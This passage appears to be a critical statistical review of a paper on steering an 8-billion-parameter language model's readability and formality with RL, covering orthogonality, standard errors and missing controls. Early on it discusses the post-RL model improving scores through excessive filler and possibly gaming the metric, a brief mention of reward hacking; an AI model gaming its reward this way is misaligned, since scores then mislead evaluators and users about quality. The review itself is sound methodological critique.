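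The rewrite is informal and full of the kinds of words that lower the Heylighen-Dewaele score. Adverbs rose from 4.3% to 14.2% of the text and interjections from 0.1% to 7.4%. Formality fell from 56.7 to 39.4, just below the bottom of the scale, where clipping removes any penalty for going further. A user who wanted a relaxed news story might find this excessive, but the score would not reflect that.

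The filler also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6. The metric counts this as a side effect, although readers probably wouldn't find the chatty version almost three grades harder. The steering error still fell from 0.564 to 0.267, while orthogonality rose from 0 for the copy to about 0.43. Of the copied texts, the post-RL model changed this one the most, so it isn't typical, but it shows that the scores can improve even when it's unclear whether the writing has.

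In their appendix, Chang and colleagues report how many unrelated outputs the relevance filter removed in the prompting, best-of-N and model comparisons. They give no count for the post-RL model, which is the most likely to have learned a new way to game the metric.

### Requests to change both attributes

The strongest claim about side effects concerns requests that training didn't include. Chang and colleagues asked both checkpoints to change difficulty and formality at once, either in the same direction ("correlated", such as harder and more formal) or in opposite directions ("anti-correlated", such as harder and less formal). The table gives average orthogonality.

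| Request | Before RL | Before RL, best of 128 | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.216 | 0.238 | 0.322 |
| Opposite directions | 0.330 | 0.341 | 0.317 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.005 |

The gap shrank almost entirely because same-direction requests got worse, by 0.106, while opposite-direction requests improved by only 0.013. If the test had equal numbers of each, average orthogonality worsened, rising from 0.273 to 0.320. The shrinking gap is therefore weak support for the paper's conclusion that the model became better at controlling each attribute independently.

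Orthogonality also means something different here. The goal space has only two attributes and the user asked to change both, so orthogonality measures uneven change rather than changes to other attributes. If the user wants both attributes to rise by 0.3 and the model raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.1, orthogonality is 0.45, even though the model made only changes the user asked for.

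Before RL, difficulty and formality tended to rise together, which helped with requests to move both in the same direction and hurt with the others. Training on one attribute at a time may have weakened that link, so the model lost its advantage on same-direction requests without gaining much on the others. That would support the more modest claim that the attributes became more independent, but it would not show that control improved. The steering errors on these requests would help test this explanation, but the paper shows them only in plots.

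One printed example shows better control. The source is a Reddit post at grade 6.0, and the request was to make it more formal and easier to read. The pre-RL model raised formality from 41.2 to 64.0 but also raised the grade to 13.2. The post-RL model raised formality to 53.7 and lowered the grade only slightly, to 5.8. It did this by using longer words and cutting the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. Chang and colleagues chose this example because it had the largest drop in sideways error, before dividing by total movement.

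### Which differences exceed the noise

The paper gives no standard errors, so the figures below are estimates calculated from its standard deviations, assuming that the scores being compared are independent samples. The last column covers the extreme case in which all 16 requests about a text give identical results, leaving only 64 independent observations in the test.

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error, 1,024 independent requests | Standard error, extreme case |
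|---|---|---|---|
| Steering error, before and after RL | −0.181 | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| Steering error, best-of-128 and after RL | −0.091 | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| Orthogonality, before and after RL | +0.013 | 0.014 | 0.055 |

The drop in steering error is about seven standard errors even in the extreme case, so the choice of test requests can't plausibly explain it. The lead over best-of-128 is more than three standard errors. The change in orthogonality is smaller than its standard error in both columns. Pairing the two models' scores by request could reduce that standard error, but the change would become significant only if their orthogonality scores had a correlation of at least about 0.77, which is unlikely for two models that edit so differently.

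The published version nevertheless states that all reported results are significant at the 5% level, by default on a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences between the two models by size and checks whether the positive or negative ones dominate, rather than comparing averages. Suppose RL added small side effects to many rewrites and removed large ones from a few. The test could then find a significant worsening while the average hardly changed. Chang and colleagues discuss the averages, for which the data are inconclusive. If they applied the test to individual requests, the result also doesn't account for the clustering of requests by source text.

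The paired requests are harder to judge because the paper doesn't report how many there were. If there were 512 of each kind, results on same-direction requests worsened by about six standard errors, or about two in the extreme case, and results on opposite-direction requests improved by less than one standard error.

### What is missing

These error bars do not include variation between training runs. Chang and colleagues report no repeat runs with different seeds, which would be useful given the odd result for the miscalibration reward. They used roughly 50 GPU-days on preliminary experiments, mostly for training, and do not describe a development set. If they chose their settings using the test requests, the reported gain is somewhat too large, although such selection is unlikely to produce a drop of 0.181.

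A supervised control arm would show whether RL was necessary. The team could have generated good rewrites by best-of-128 sampling on the training texts, then trained the model to imitate them. If imitation also reduced the error to around 0.12, the improvement would be due to the selected outputs rather than the RL algorithm.

The easiest addition would be a metric that was not used in training. A different readability formula, a separate formality classifier and a few human readers could all score the existing rewrites without any further training. Tests of general ability would require new outputs, and the paper reports no such tests for the post-RL model.

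Finally, the RL result covers two attributes and one model with 8 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues acknowledge both limits and expect that larger models might gain more, while additional attributes could bring new difficulties. Other teams can test this with the public code in MLD3's repository, *Measuring the steerability of large language models*. The repository documents the evaluation well, but it lists RL fine-tuning as "supported but undocumented" and describes its scripts for such features as little tested. Repeating the training will therefore probably take more work than repeating the evaluation.
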